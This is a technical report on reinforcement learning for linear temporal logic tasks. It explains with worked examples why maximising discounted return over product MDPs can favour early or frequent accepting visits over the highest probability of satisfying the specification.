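# Discount factors and the gap between discounted return and the probability of satisfying a temporal logic specification

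## Satisfaction probability, discounted return and the product of environment and automaton

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how events unfold over time, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for verifying computer programs. A designer can also write a task as an LTL formula and have a learning agent find behaviour that satisfies it. In a random environment even the best behaviour may fail, so the aim is to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. Standard learning algorithms instead maximise the discounted return, a sum of rewards in which later rewards count for less. To use them on an LTL task, the designer has to choose rewards and a discount factor so that the behaviour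 with the highest return is also the most likely to satisfy the formula, and the obvious choices of rewards and discount factor do not always achieve this.

*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) uses a grid-world task in which a robot must keep returning to a charging point and never enter a danger zone. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a richer version, in which the robot also checks on a baby and notifies an adult if the baby wakes.

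### The environment and the policy

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual model of an environment with chance in it. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. That distribution depends on the current state and action only, however the agent got there. For temporal logic each state also carries labels, the basic facts that hold in it. The robot's MDP can be as small as this:

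- **Hall.** The robot starts here and has one action, driving through a slippery doorway. It reaches the charger with probability 0.9 and slides into the danger zone with probability 0.1.
- **Charger**, with label c. The one action leads to the corridor.
- **Corridor.** There are two actions. "Direct" takes the robot back to the charger for certain. "Wander" takes it there with probability 1/4 and otherwise leaves it in the corridor.
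- **Danger zone**, with label d. The robot can drive out again, and arrives at the charger.

A run is the infinite sequence of states the robot passes through. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from the history so far, possibly at random; a memoryless policy uses only the current state. This robot has a choice only in the corridor, so there are two deterministic memoryless policies, the direct one and the wandering one. Fixing the policy leaves no choices open, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain.

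### The task as a formula

LTL builds formulas from the labels with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" and a few operators about time. Four patterns matter most here:

- F φ ("finally"): φ holds now or at some later time.
- G φ ("globally"): φ holds now and at every later time.
- GF φ: at every time, φ holds then or later still, so φ holds infinitely often.
- FG φ: from some time on, φ holds for good.

The robot satisfies GF c if it keeps returning to the charger, and FG c if it eventually parks there and never leaves. The example task is GF c ∧ G ¬d.

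A run either satisfies this formula or fails it. A robot that charges once a year forever and never enters the danger zone satisfies it, while one that charges every minute for a century and then enters the danger zone once fails. A policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that a run it produces satisfies the formula. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, call maximising this probability the standard starting point for learning from LTL. *PlatoLTL* (2026) still uses the same definition, writing it as the expected value of an indicator that equals 1 on satisfying runs and 0 on all others.

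### From formula to product

Because the robot moves one step at a time, it needs a way to track progress on a formula about the whole infinite run. An automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the labels along the run, does this. The type in common use is the limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, and Sickert, Esparza and colleagues, in *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic*, show how to build one directly from a formula. In the automaton's initial part, each state records what the rest of the run must still satisfy. At any moment the automaton may jump, without reading a label, into its accepting part, and the jump amounts to a guess about which of the "always" conditions inside the formula hold from now on. After the jump every move follows from the labels alone, and these moves check the guess. Certain states in this part are accepting states, and the automaton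 accepts a run that visits accepting states infinitely often; this is Büchi acceptance. The product MDP then pairs every environment state with every automaton state. An ordinary action moves the environment half of the pair by its usual probabilities and the automaton half by the new label, and a jump becomes an extra action that changes only the automaton half. A product state is accepting if its automaton half is. (Hahn and colleagues mark accepting transitions instead, which makes no difference to the idea.)

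Voloshin and colleagues illustrate the jump with the task FG y, which means reaching a yellow zone and staying there. Their automaton stays in state 0 until the agent chooses to jump to state 1, the accepting state. After the jump, any step outside the yellow zone sends the automaton to a sink that it cannot leave, so the run fails if the agent jumps too early.

The charging task needs no jumps. Three automaton states suffice: "charged" when the robot has just reached the charger, "waiting" when it has not, and "failed" from its first entry into the danger zone onwards. Only "charged" is accepting. The product has twelve pairs of environment and automaton states, of which the robot can reach six. The charger appears in two of these six, (charger, charged) and (charger, failed). The product is needed because the environment state alone does not show whether a robot at the charger has already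 failed by entering the danger zone.

Products can quickly become large. In the nursery task of Bozkurt and colleagues, an automaton of 47 states gives a product of 940. Bozkurt and colleagues note that a memoryless policy that is best for the Büchi condition on the product yields a best policy for the formula in the original environment, with the finite automaton as its only memory. A badly timed jump can lose acceptance on a run that satisfies the formula, so a given policy's probability of acceptance in the product may be lower than its satisfaction probability. Hahn and colleagues recall that the acceptance probability is never higher, and that some memoryless policy on the product attains the optimal satisfaction probability. Maximising the probability of acceptance in the product therefore still finds a best policy for the formula. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using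 Differentiable Simulation* (2025) makes the same reduction, maximising the probability of reaching accepting product states infinitely often.

### Where a run ends up

In a finite product under a fixed memoryless policy, which states a run visits infinitely often depends on which recurrent class it ends up in. A recurrent class, which much of the literature calls a "bottom strongly connected component", is a set of states that can all reach one another and that the run cannot leave. A state outside every recurrent class is transient, and a run visits it only finitely many times.

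In *Qualitative Properties*, a lecture on verifying probabilistic systems, Katoen (2011) proves that a run of a finite Markov chain ends in a recurrent class with probability one and visits every state of that class infinitely often. Because the chain has finitely many states, an infinite run must visit some state t infinitely often. If a path leads from t to another state u, the run has the same positive chance of following that path each time it visits t, so with probability one it follows the path infinitely often. The run therefore keeps returning to every state it can reach from t. This means that the states it visits infinitely often can all reach one another and cannot reach any other state, so they form a recurrent class.

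The satisfaction probability follows at once. If the class where the run settles contains an accepting state, the run visits that state forever and the automaton accepts. If the class contains none, accepting visits come to an end. Leaving aside the complication about jumps, the satisfaction probability is the chance of ending in a recurrent class that contains an accepting state, and one can compute that chance by solving a system of linear equations. For the robot's direct policy the product looks like this:

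| Product state | Next state | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| (hall, waiting) | (charger, charged) with probability 0.9, (danger zone, failed) with probability 0.1 | transient |
| (charger, charged) | (corridor, waiting) | recurrent, accepting |
| (corridor, waiting) | (charger, charged) | recurrent |
| (danger zone, failed) | (charger, failed) | transient |
| (charger, failed) | (corridor, failed) | recurrent |
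| (corridor, failed) | (charger, failed) | recurrent |

There are two recurrent classes, and the run ends in the one with the accepting state with probability 0.9. The wandering policy also scores 0.9, even if "wander" succeeds only once in a thousand tries, since it only slows the trip back to the charger. More generally, Katoen stresses that in a finite chain, whether an event of this type has probability one depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. This can fail in an infinite chain. On an endless line of states, a random walk that steps away from its starting point with probability p keeps coming back forever if p is at most 1/2, and almost surely stops coming back if p is larger, although the possible moves are the same.

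Small risks, on the other hand, can greatly reduce the satisfaction probability. Suppose there is oil on the corridor floor, so that the direct action slides into the danger zone once in a thousand trips. The good class now has an exit that the run will eventually take, so the satisfaction probability drops from 0.9 to 0. A robot that gets through the doorway will still charge about a thousand times, on average, before it slides. These are all transient accepting visits, meaning visits to an accepting state on a run that later stops making them and so fails.

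### Return and average reward

When the transition probabilities are known, verification software can find the best policy directly, by locating the good regions of the product and maximising the probability of reaching them. A learning agent does not know the probabilities, and Bozkurt and colleagues assume that it does not even know which of them are zero. It also cannot observe whether a run satisfies the formula. Voloshin and colleagues point out that a finite part of a run gives evidence about this, but no proof without further knowledge of the environment. The agent can observe visits to accepting states, so the usual approach is to define a surrogate reward, for instance 1 at every accepting product state and 0 everywhere else, and let the agent collect as much of it as possible.

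Adding up this reward without any discount does not work, because the total is infinite for every policy with a positive satisfaction probability, be it 0.9 or 0.001. Discounting makes the total finite. With r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on as the rewards along a run, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the discounted return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

and the agent maximises its expected value. Average reward is the main alternative. It is the expected reward over the first N steps, divided by N, in the limit as N grows without bound.

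In *Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey of the field, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore show that the choice of criterion can change which action is best even in an ordinary reward problem. In their example, the agent starts with a choice of three actions. With γ = 0.9 the returns are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second action is best. With γ = 0.2 the first is best, and under average reward the third is. They also note a weakness of average reward, which is that rewards earned in an initial stretch of the run do not affect the average. For an LTL task this is partly welcome, since a finite number of accepting visits does not affect whether a run satisfies a Büchi condition either.

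The discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ approaches the average reward as γ approaches 1. This follows from the classical expansion that Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) give in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, in which the expected return equals the average reward divided by 1 − γ, plus a constant that reflects the early part of the run, plus an error that tends to zero. At γ = 0.99, the robot's direct policy has a return of 44.8, or 0.448 after multiplication by 1 − γ, and an average reward of 0.45.

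### Discounting as a chance of stopping

Kaelbling and colleagues mention that γ can also be read as "a probability of living another step". This reading explains much of what goes wrong with discounting. If the run stops for good with probability 1 − γ after every step, it is still going at step t, and collects the reward due there, with probability γᵗ. The expected total undiscounted reward up to the stop therefore equals the expected discounted return. *Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes building the stop into the MDP by multiplying every transition probability by γ and sending the remaining 1 − γ to an exit that gives no reward.

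Some systems do have a chance of stopping at each step. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) treats discounting as a rough model of a process with a finite lifetime. Its example is a plant that operates in one-hour steps and has a 70% chance of lasting twenty years, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.999998. Reinforcement learning practice often uses values like 0.99, which corresponds to an expected life of a hundred steps. Dewanto and Gallagher add that discounting is equivalent to random stopping only if the stop is independent of the agent's states and actions.

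An LTL task such as "keep charging forever" has no end, so the stop is an artefact of the method. It also changes the structure of the product. When every step has a chance of stopping, the exit is the only recurrent class, so every accepting state is transient and no policy visits accepting states infinitely often with positive probability. With a reward of 1 per accepting visit, the return is the expected number of accepting visits before the stop.

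But the chance of stopping need not be the same at every step. Hahn and colleagues allow stopping only on accepting transitions, and *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) shows that this is equivalent to discounting only when the agent earns a reward. Several of the proposed repairs change which steps carry a chance of stopping.

### Where the two objectives part

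Satisfaction depends only on whether accepting visits go on forever. Return depends as well on when they start and how closely they follow one another. The robot's numbers, for a reward of 1 at each accepting visit, make the difference plain:

| Behaviour | Satisfaction probability | Return at γ = 0.9 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.9 | 4.26 | 0.45 |
| Wandering | 0.9 | 2.15 | 0.18 |
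| Direct, with oil in the corridor | 0 | 4.25 | 0 |

The direct and wandering policies are equally good at the task, but the direct policy earns about twice the return because it charges every second step, while the wandering policy charges every fifth step on average. Similarly, five extra steps in the hall would cut every return by about 40% without changing any satisfaction probability. The oil turns a policy that usually succeeds into one that always fails, but barely changes the return, because a run that stops after ten steps on average will rarely reach the accident.

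Average reward does reflect the oil, but it too depends on how often accepting visits occur. Hahn and colleagues argue more generally that a policy that is sure to accept, with one accepting transition every ten steps, is better than a policy with an even chance of two outcomes, accepting transitions at every step or none ever. Average reward ranks the second policy higher, at 0.5 against 0.1.

A preference for earlier or more frequent accepting visits is harmless when it only decides between policies with the same satisfaction probability. It becomes a problem when an agent can get such visits by accepting a greater chance of failure. A discount factor closer to one can remove the incentive to take that risk for an earlier start, but it may not do so when the risk brings a permanently higher frequency of visits.

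## How ordinary discounting favours early progress over certain success

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) gives agents that must carry out many different LTL tasks a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state, discounted by the same γ at every step. Visits in the distant future add almost nothing to this return, although satisfaction depends only on them. An agent that maximises the return may therefore choose a route that collects accepting visits early but is certain to fail, because the visits on the successful route start too late. It may also prefer an early chance of success to a later certainty.

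The two examples below each show one error. The examples and their thresholds are original to this report. In both, a successful run ends in an accepting loop, an accepting state that it never leaves, so it makes an accepting visit at every step from then on. The routes therefore differ only in timing and risk.

### Example 1: certain failure chosen over certain success

The agent picks one of two routes at the start and has no choices after that.

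- **Route C** visits an accepting state at each of steps 0 to 19, then falls into a trap with no accepting states.
- **Route D** makes no accepting visits at steps 0 to 99, then enters an accepting loop at step 100.

Route C has satisfaction probability 0 and route D has satisfaction probability 1. Their returns are

C: 1 + γ + … + γ¹⁹ = (1 − γ²⁰)/(1 − γ)

D: γ¹⁰⁰ + γ¹⁰¹ + … = γ¹⁰⁰/(1 − γ)

Route D has the higher discounted return if and only if γ¹⁰⁰ + γ²⁰ > 1. The left side increases with γ, so this holds when γ is above about 0.986.

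| γ | Return of C | Return of D | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 12.8 | 0.1 | C, which always fails |
| 0.98 | 16.6 | 6.6 | C, which always fails |
| 0.99 | 18.2 | 36.6 | D, which always succeeds |
| 0.999 | 19.8 | 904.8 | D, which always succeeds |

More training would not help at γ = 0.98. An agent with perfect knowledge of both routes would still choose C, because C has the higher return. Discounting at this rate is equivalent to a 2% chance of stopping after every step, so a run on route D has only a 13% chance of lasting until step 100. A run that gets that far makes 50 accepting visits on average, for an overall average of 6.6, as shown in the table. A run on route C usually makes most of its 20 visits before it stops.

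The error occurs only when C has transient accepting visits and D has a delay. Without the delay, D would earn a reward at every step from the start and beat C at any γ. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) lists the same two quantities to keep small: the rewards on runs that end in a rejecting recurrent class, and the discount lost at non-accepting states on runs that end in an accepting one.

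Hahn and colleagues used a model of this shape, called "deferred", as one of their test problems for a scheme that discounts only accepting transitions. One action leads into a chain of states with accepting transitions all along it but none at the end. The other leads into a chain with no accepting transitions until the run reaches an accepting component. Under ordinary discounting, if both chains have n steps and the final component accepts at every step, the second action has the higher return only when γⁿ > 1/2. For chains of 20 steps, this requires a γ above 0.966.

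### Example 2: an early chance against a late certainty

Discounting can also mislead an agent when there are no transient accepting visits at all.

- **The early route** enters an accepting loop after 1 step with probability 0.9, and otherwise falls into a trap.
- **The late route** enters an accepting loop after 101 steps with certainty.

The early route's return is 0.9γ/(1 − γ), and the late route's is γ¹⁰¹/(1 − γ). Dividing both by γ/(1 − γ) gives 0.9 and γ¹⁰⁰, so the late route has the higher return only if γ¹⁰⁰ > 0.9, which requires γ above about 0.99895. At γ = 0.99, which was high enough in Example 1, the early route is ahead by 89.1 to 36.2. It is still ahead at 0.998, by 449.1 to 408.5, but at 0.999 the late route is slightly ahead, by 903.9 to 899.1.

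This threshold is much closer to 1 than the threshold in Example 1. There, the failing route's total reward could never exceed 20, while the successful route's return grew without limit as γ approached 1. Here both returns grow without limit, and only the difference between satisfaction probabilities of 0.9 and 1 can make up for the delay. If the early route failed once in a hundred runs instead of once in ten, γ would have to exceed about 0.9999. The mistake would also be less serious, since the agent would give up one percentage point of satisfaction probability instead of ten.

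In general, an immediate route with success probability γᵏ is worth as much as a certain route that starts k steps later. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about tasks that require reaching a target state. Standard discounted algorithms such as Q-learning assign a value of γᵏ to a run that first reaches the target at step k, whereas the task assigns 1 to every run that reaches it.

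The agent can also be viewed as correctly solving a different task. In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) define a variant of LTL in which each temporal operator has a constant probability of expiring at every step, and describe this as a generalisation of discounting. "Eventually p" then means that p happens before a random deadline. In Example 2 with γ = 0.99, the early route reaches its loop before such a deadline with probability 0.89, and the late route with probability 0.36. The early route is therefore the right choice for a task with that deadline, but the LTL formula has no deadline.

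### The size of the effect at discount factors in use

Jackermeier and Abate's experiments use γ = 0.94 in LetterWorld, a 7 × 7 grid of letters; γ = 0.98 in FlatWorld, a plane with overlapping coloured regions; and γ = 0.998 in ZoneEnv, where a simulated robot steers between coloured zones. To give an idea of how much this matters in practice, the table shows the break-even probability γᵏ for two delays at each value.

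| γ | Delay of 10 steps | Delay of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.002 |
| 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Delays of 100 steps are realistic in ZoneEnv, where the trained agent takes between about 100 and 320 steps on average to finish the finite tasks that Jackermeier and Abate report. In one of their motivating examples from this environment, a robot may go to either a green or a yellow zone but must never touch blue, and it should choose yellow because yellow is safer. If yellow took 100 steps longer to reach, an agent maximising return at γ = 0.998 would still head for green unless green's chance of success were below about 82% of yellow's.

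Jackermeier and Abate acknowledge that the policy with the highest return may not have the highest satisfaction probability, but argue that in practice people often prefer a faster policy even if it succeeds slightly less often. Whether the reduction in success is slight depends on γ and on the delays in the environment. At γ = 0.94, an agent would accept a failure rate of up to 46% to finish ten steps sooner.

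Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, study LTL formulas over finite episodes, with a reward of 1 at the end of an episode that satisfies the formula. In this setting, discounting can change the ranking of policies only when successes come at different times. If every episode lasts exactly H steps, discounting multiplies every policy's return by the same γᴴ, so the ranking stays the same. But episodes commonly end as soon as the agent succeeds or can no longer succeed. A success at step T then earns γᵀ, so the ranking may change.

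Adalat and colleagues also prove that the expected return falls short of the satisfaction probability by at most ξ if γ is at least (1 − ξ)^(1/H), where H is now the maximum length of an episode. With ξ = 0.1 and H = 100, this gives 0.99895, the threshold of Example 2. They point out that setting γ = 1 avoids the bias completely, because an episode with a single final reward has a finite return even without discounting. This solution does not work for an infinite run with a reward at every accepting visit.

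### Why no single discount factor suits every environment

In both examples a high enough γ cures the error. The average reward, which the return times 1 − γ approaches as γ nears 1, equals the satisfaction probability here, because every accepting loop accepts at every step. (Where loops accept at different rates the cure can fail, and Voloshin and colleagues give an environment in which no γ works.)

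A longer delay requires a higher γ. If the late route in Example 2 starts k steps after the early one, the condition is γᵏ > 0.9, so for long delays 1 − γ must be smaller than about 0.105/k. A delay ten times as long therefore requires γ to be ten times as close to one. In Example 1, a delay of k steps on route D gives the condition γᵏ + γ²⁰ > 1, and the threshold for γ rises more slowly with k.

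| Delay k | Threshold in Example 1 | Threshold in Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.953 | 0.9895 |
| 100 | 0.986 | 0.99895 |
| 1,000 | 0.9971 | 0.999895 |
| 10,000 | 0.99953 | 0.9999895 |

For any fixed γ below one, the error recurs if the delay is long enough. A designer who knew the longest relevant delay could choose γ accordingly, but delays depend on transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not know in advance. Suppose that the late route in Example 2 leads after one step to a waiting state, from which the run enters the accepting loop with probability q at each step. Success is certain for every q above zero, and the average wait is 1/q steps. The late route now has the higher return only if γ > 1/(1 + q/9). This threshold is 0.9989 for q = 0.01 and 0.999989 for q = 0.0001, so γ = 0.999 gives the right policy in the first environment and the wrong one in the second, although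 both have the same states, actions and possible moves.

Changing the rewards instead of γ is not a general solution, because rewards that suit one environment can fail in another. Littman and colleagues show this with a task of reaching a goal without ever touching a bad state. One action always passes through a bad state once on its way to the goal. The other gets stuck in a bad state forever with probability p, and otherwise reaches the goal cleanly, so it is the only action that can succeed. With γ = 0.8, a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty at every visit to a bad state, any penalty above 0.16 makes the second action optimal if p = 0.1. If p = 0.3, no penalty makes it optimal, because a stuck agent is penalised again at every step. Littman and colleagues solve this by adding a memory of whether the agent has already touched a bad state, so that it is penalised only once. A product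 MDP has this memory built in.

Memory does not solve the problem of delay, however. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that for the task F b, reaching a state labelled b, there is an environment structure for which no choice of rewards and γ is right for all transition probabilities, even if the rewards can depend on the whole history. The proof uses four states and a choice between two actions. "Gamble" leads to b with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. "Wait" leads to a waiting state, from which the run moves to b with probability q at each step.

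Suppose that some rewards and some γ did work for all values of p and q.

1. Take p = 1 and q = 0. Gambling always succeeds and waiting never does, so gambling must have the higher return, by some margin ε.
2. Because of the discount, everything after some step t adds less than ε to the return, so the first t steps must account for part of the margin.
3. Now make q positive but so small that the run is almost certainly still waiting at step t, and lower p to just below 1. Both returns barely change, so gambling still has the higher return.
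4. But waiting now succeeds with probability one and gambling does not. The policy with the highest return is therefore wrong.

The argument works because the probability that waiting satisfies the specification jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as q is positive, while the discounted return of waiting changes only gradually. Palasamudram and colleagues add that no such translation preserves near-optimality either. They also note that reaching a target is the core problem for every LTL formula once the good regions of the product are known.

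The theorem applies when the designer fixes the rewards and γ before knowing the transition probabilities. A suitable γ may still exist for each particular environment, as it does in both examples, or one value may suit a whole family of environments with limited delays. Finding such a value is difficult in practice because, as Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) note in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, the critical discount factor depends on dynamics that the agent has yet to learn.

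## Why raising a single discount factor does not always help

A high enough γ makes up for reaching accepting states late, but it may not make up for visiting them less often, because that loss continues throughout the run. If a riskier policy visits accepting states more often, a higher γ gives more weight to that advantage, so the agent may take a risk it would have avoided at a lower γ.

### A slow, certain loop against a fast, risky one

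Voloshin and colleagues demonstrate this with a single choice between two actions.

- **Action A** leads to an accepting state for certain, and the run then makes an accepting visit every 2 steps.
- **Action B** leads with probability α to an accepting state that the run revisits at every step. Otherwise the run falls into a sink with no accepting states.

Action A has satisfaction probability 1, and action B has satisfaction probability α. The first accepting visit comes equally soon after either action, so the returns can be counted from there:

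A: 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²)

B: α(1 + γ + γ² + …) = α/(1 − γ)

Since 1 − γ² = (1 − γ)(1 + γ), action B has the higher return if and only if α > 1/(1 + γ), or equivalently γ > 1/α − 1. For α = 0.9, B has the higher return for every γ above about 0.11.

| γ | Return of A | Return of B (α = 0.9) | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.00 | A, which always succeeds |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.80 | B, which fails once in ten runs |
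| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.0 | B |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 90.0 | B |
| 0.999 | 500.3 | 900.0 | B |

In this example, raising γ from 0.1 creates the error, and raising it further never removes it. Keeping γ below 0.11 is impractical because the agent then discounts later rewards so heavily that it would prefer an 11% chance of success now to certain success one step later.

In a figure caption, Voloshin and colleagues write that for α between 1/2 and 1 the agent chooses B at any γ. This is too strong, since by their formula A has the higher return whenever γ is below 1/α − 1. Their general claim that no γ is safe holds if it means that no single γ leads to the right choice for every α. For any γ between 0 and 1, the agent chooses wrongly when α lies between 1/(1 + γ) and 1.

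The caption also becomes true if we change the example so that A's first accepting visit comes one step later than B's. A's return is then γ/(1 − γ²), which exceeds B's only if α < γ/(1 + γ). This bound is below 1/2 for every γ below one, so no discount factor gives the right action if α is 1/2 or more.

The agent will accept a much lower probability of satisfying the specification if the safe loop is slower. If A's loop makes an accepting visit every k steps, B has the higher return when α exceeds the break-even value (1 − γ)/(1 − γᵏ), shown in the table.

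| Steps between visits under A | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | Limit as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.526 | 0.503 | 0.500 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0.154 | 0.105 | 0.100 | 1/10 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 1/100 |

The values fall from left to right, so an agent with a higher discount factor will accept a riskier route. With 100 steps between visits and γ = 0.999, it would choose a route that fails in almost 99% of runs over one that is certain to succeed.

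### What a high discount factor maximises

Multiplying the two returns by 1 − γ gives 1/(1 + γ) for A and α for B. As γ approaches one, A's value falls to 1/2 and B's stays at α. These limits are the actions' average rewards. In general, if a policy succeeds with probability p and its successful runs make accepting visits at a long-run frequency f, its average reward is p × f. With γ close to one, the agent therefore ranks policies by this product, but the task is to maximise p alone.

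A high γ does remove some errors. A policy that almost surely fails has an average reward of zero, so for γ close enough to one the agent will not prefer it to a policy with some chance of success. The same applies to a risk that recurs on every trip round a loop, like the oil in the robot's corridor. The risks that a high γ still encourages are those the agent takes once, or a limited number of times, to reach a faster loop.

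The frequencies limit how much satisfaction probability the agent can lose. Suppose every accepting loop in which a run can settle has frequency between f_min and f_max, and the best policy has satisfaction probability p\*. The best policy's average reward is at least p\* × f_min. A policy with satisfaction probability p has average reward at most p × f_max, so it can match the best policy's reward only if p is at least p\* × f_min/f_max. In Voloshin and colleagues' example, the frequencies are 1/2 and 1, so the agent's satisfaction probability is at least half of the best. If all accepting loops have the same frequency, the bound equals p\* and the agent loses no satisfaction probability.

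A designer who knew the frequencies could also adjust the rewards to compensate for them. Doubling the reward in A's loop would give A an average reward of 1, which is more than α. But the frequencies depend on the policy and, like the delays, on transition probabilities that the agent has not yet learned. Average-reward methods have the same problem and need a different reward scheme to avoid it.

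Hahn, Perez and colleagues, in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020), define a policy as Blackwell-optimal if there is some λ₀ below one such that the policy maximises the discounted return for every discount factor between λ₀ and one. Every finite MDP has a Blackwell-optimal policy, and every such policy also maximises average reward. Once γ exceeds λ₀, which can be extremely close to one, the policy therefore remains optimal as γ is raised further towards one.

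In the example with α = 0.9, B is the Blackwell-optimal action and λ₀ is about 0.11. A designer who kept raising γ until the best policy stopped changing would settle on B and might take that stability as a sign that B was correct. Blackwell optimality guarantees only that the policy is best for the given rewards at every γ sufficiently close to 1. If the rewards favour frequent visits over certain success, the Blackwell-optimal policy will too.

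### The claim that a large enough discount factor suffices

The idea that a high γ is enough goes back to the first attempt to learn LTL tasks from rewards without a known model, *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014). It used a Rabin automaton, whose acceptance condition is a list of pairs (G, B) of state sets. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits G infinitely often and B only finitely often. Sadigh and colleagues gave a positive reward in G and a negative one in B, and ran the learning algorithm separately for each pair.

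Their main theorem concerns tasks that some policy satisfies with probability one. It states that, for at least one pair (G, B), every return-maximising policy satisfies the formula with probability one if the discount factor γ is above some threshold below one and the penalty is harsher than some threshold. The intuition was that a γ close to one forces the agent to keep visiting G, while a harsh penalty keeps it out of B in the long run. In one test, with γ = 0.98 and rewards of 500 and −500, the method learned a policy for an agent that had to keep visiting two regions of a 5 × 5 grid and avoid a third.

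Voloshin and colleagues' example shows a gap in Sadigh and colleagues' proof. The proof assumes, for contradiction, that a return-maximising policy can end up in a recurrent class that contains no state of G. It takes a state s in that class, where this policy's return is zero or less, and argues that any policy that satisfies the formula with probability one must have a positive return from s. But such a policy only has to succeed from the initial state and may never visit s. If s is the sink behind action B, every policy has a return of zero there, so there is no contradiction.

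The argument does work for a Büchi condition if the agent can satisfy the formula with probability one from every product state. An agent in a loop without accepting states could then always do better by leaving it. The frequency error can therefore occur only if the agent can fail in a way it cannot fully recover from, such as entering the danger zone in the robot's task.

Hahn and colleagues refuted the theorem in an October 2018 preprint, which appeared in 2019 at TACAS, a conference on formal verification. They used Blackwell optimality to restate the claim in terms of average reward, then gave two counterexamples.

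Their Example 2 shows the frequency error on its own. A robot on a small grid must keep visiting green cells and never enter a blue one. From the starting cell, a safe action guarantees success, with an accepting transition every other step. A risky action leads with probability p to a green cell where the robot can make an accepting transition at every step, and otherwise the robot fails. The average rewards are 1/2 for the safe action and p for the risky one, so the risky action is best under average reward when p is above 1/2. It is then also best under discounted reward once the discount factor is high enough. The set B is empty here, so a harsher penalty makes no difference.

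Example 1 shows a separate flaw, caused by having to choose a Rabin pair in advance. The grid has two rows and two columns, and the robot starts in one corner. It can rest, or it can "go", which takes it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The robot satisfies the specification if it eventually stays forever in either cell next to the start and never enters the cell diagonally opposite the start. Going once and then resting forever succeeds with probability one. However, each Rabin pair rewards only one of the two good cells, so a robot that lands in the other earns more reward by going again and risking the forbidden cell. The resulting policy satisfies the specification with probability 1/(2 − p) under the first pair and 1/(1 + p) under the second, both of which equal 2/3 when p = 1/2.

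Büchi automata avoid this second flaw because they have no pairs to choose between. The frequency error remains, since Example 2 needs only a deterministic Büchi automaton. Sadigh and colleagues had also conjectured that, with suitable rewards, their method would maximise satisfaction probability even when no policy could succeed with probability one. The counterexamples rule this out too, because the method fails even when some policy can succeed with probability one.

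### Constant-discount schemes and the reply to the counterexample

In *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening kept the constant discount but replaced the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. This automaton can have several accepting sets, and a run must visit all of them infinitely often to satisfy the formula. The agent earns a positive reward for visiting a set it has not yet visited in the current round, and a new round starts once it has visited them all. It therefore cannot keep collecting reward by returning to one set while neglecting another. They argue that maximising reward must also maximise satisfaction probability because satisfying the formula is the only source of reward, but they overlook that two runs can both satisfy the formula and earn very different returns.

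In *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues (2019) applied the same scheme to environments where the labels are random. One of their theorems states that the return-maximising policy satisfies the formula with positive probability if any policy does. This is correct for γ close enough to one, because only runs that satisfy the formula keep earning rewards forever. A second theorem states that the policy maximises satisfaction probability, which is false in general. The proof relies on the discounted return being a constant c times the satisfaction probability, but c depends on the policy. In Voloshin and colleagues' example, c is 1/(1 − γ²) for A and 1/(1 − γ) for B.

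In an appendix, Hasanbeig and colleagues answer the counterexample, in a version where the certain action makes an accepting visit only every third step. Their two actions have these returns, for a reward of 1 per visit:

Left: γ² + γ⁵ + γ⁸ + … = γ²/(1 − γ³)

Right: (1 − ν)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = (1 − ν)/(1 − γ)

The left action always succeeds, and the right action fails with probability ν. The left action has the higher return only if γ²/(1 + γ + γ²) > 1 − ν. This fraction rises with γ but stays below 1/3 for γ < 1, so a suitable γ exists only if the right action fails more than two thirds of the time. Any γ above about 0.64 is enough when ν = 0.8, but no γ below one gives the left action the higher return when ν = 0.1.

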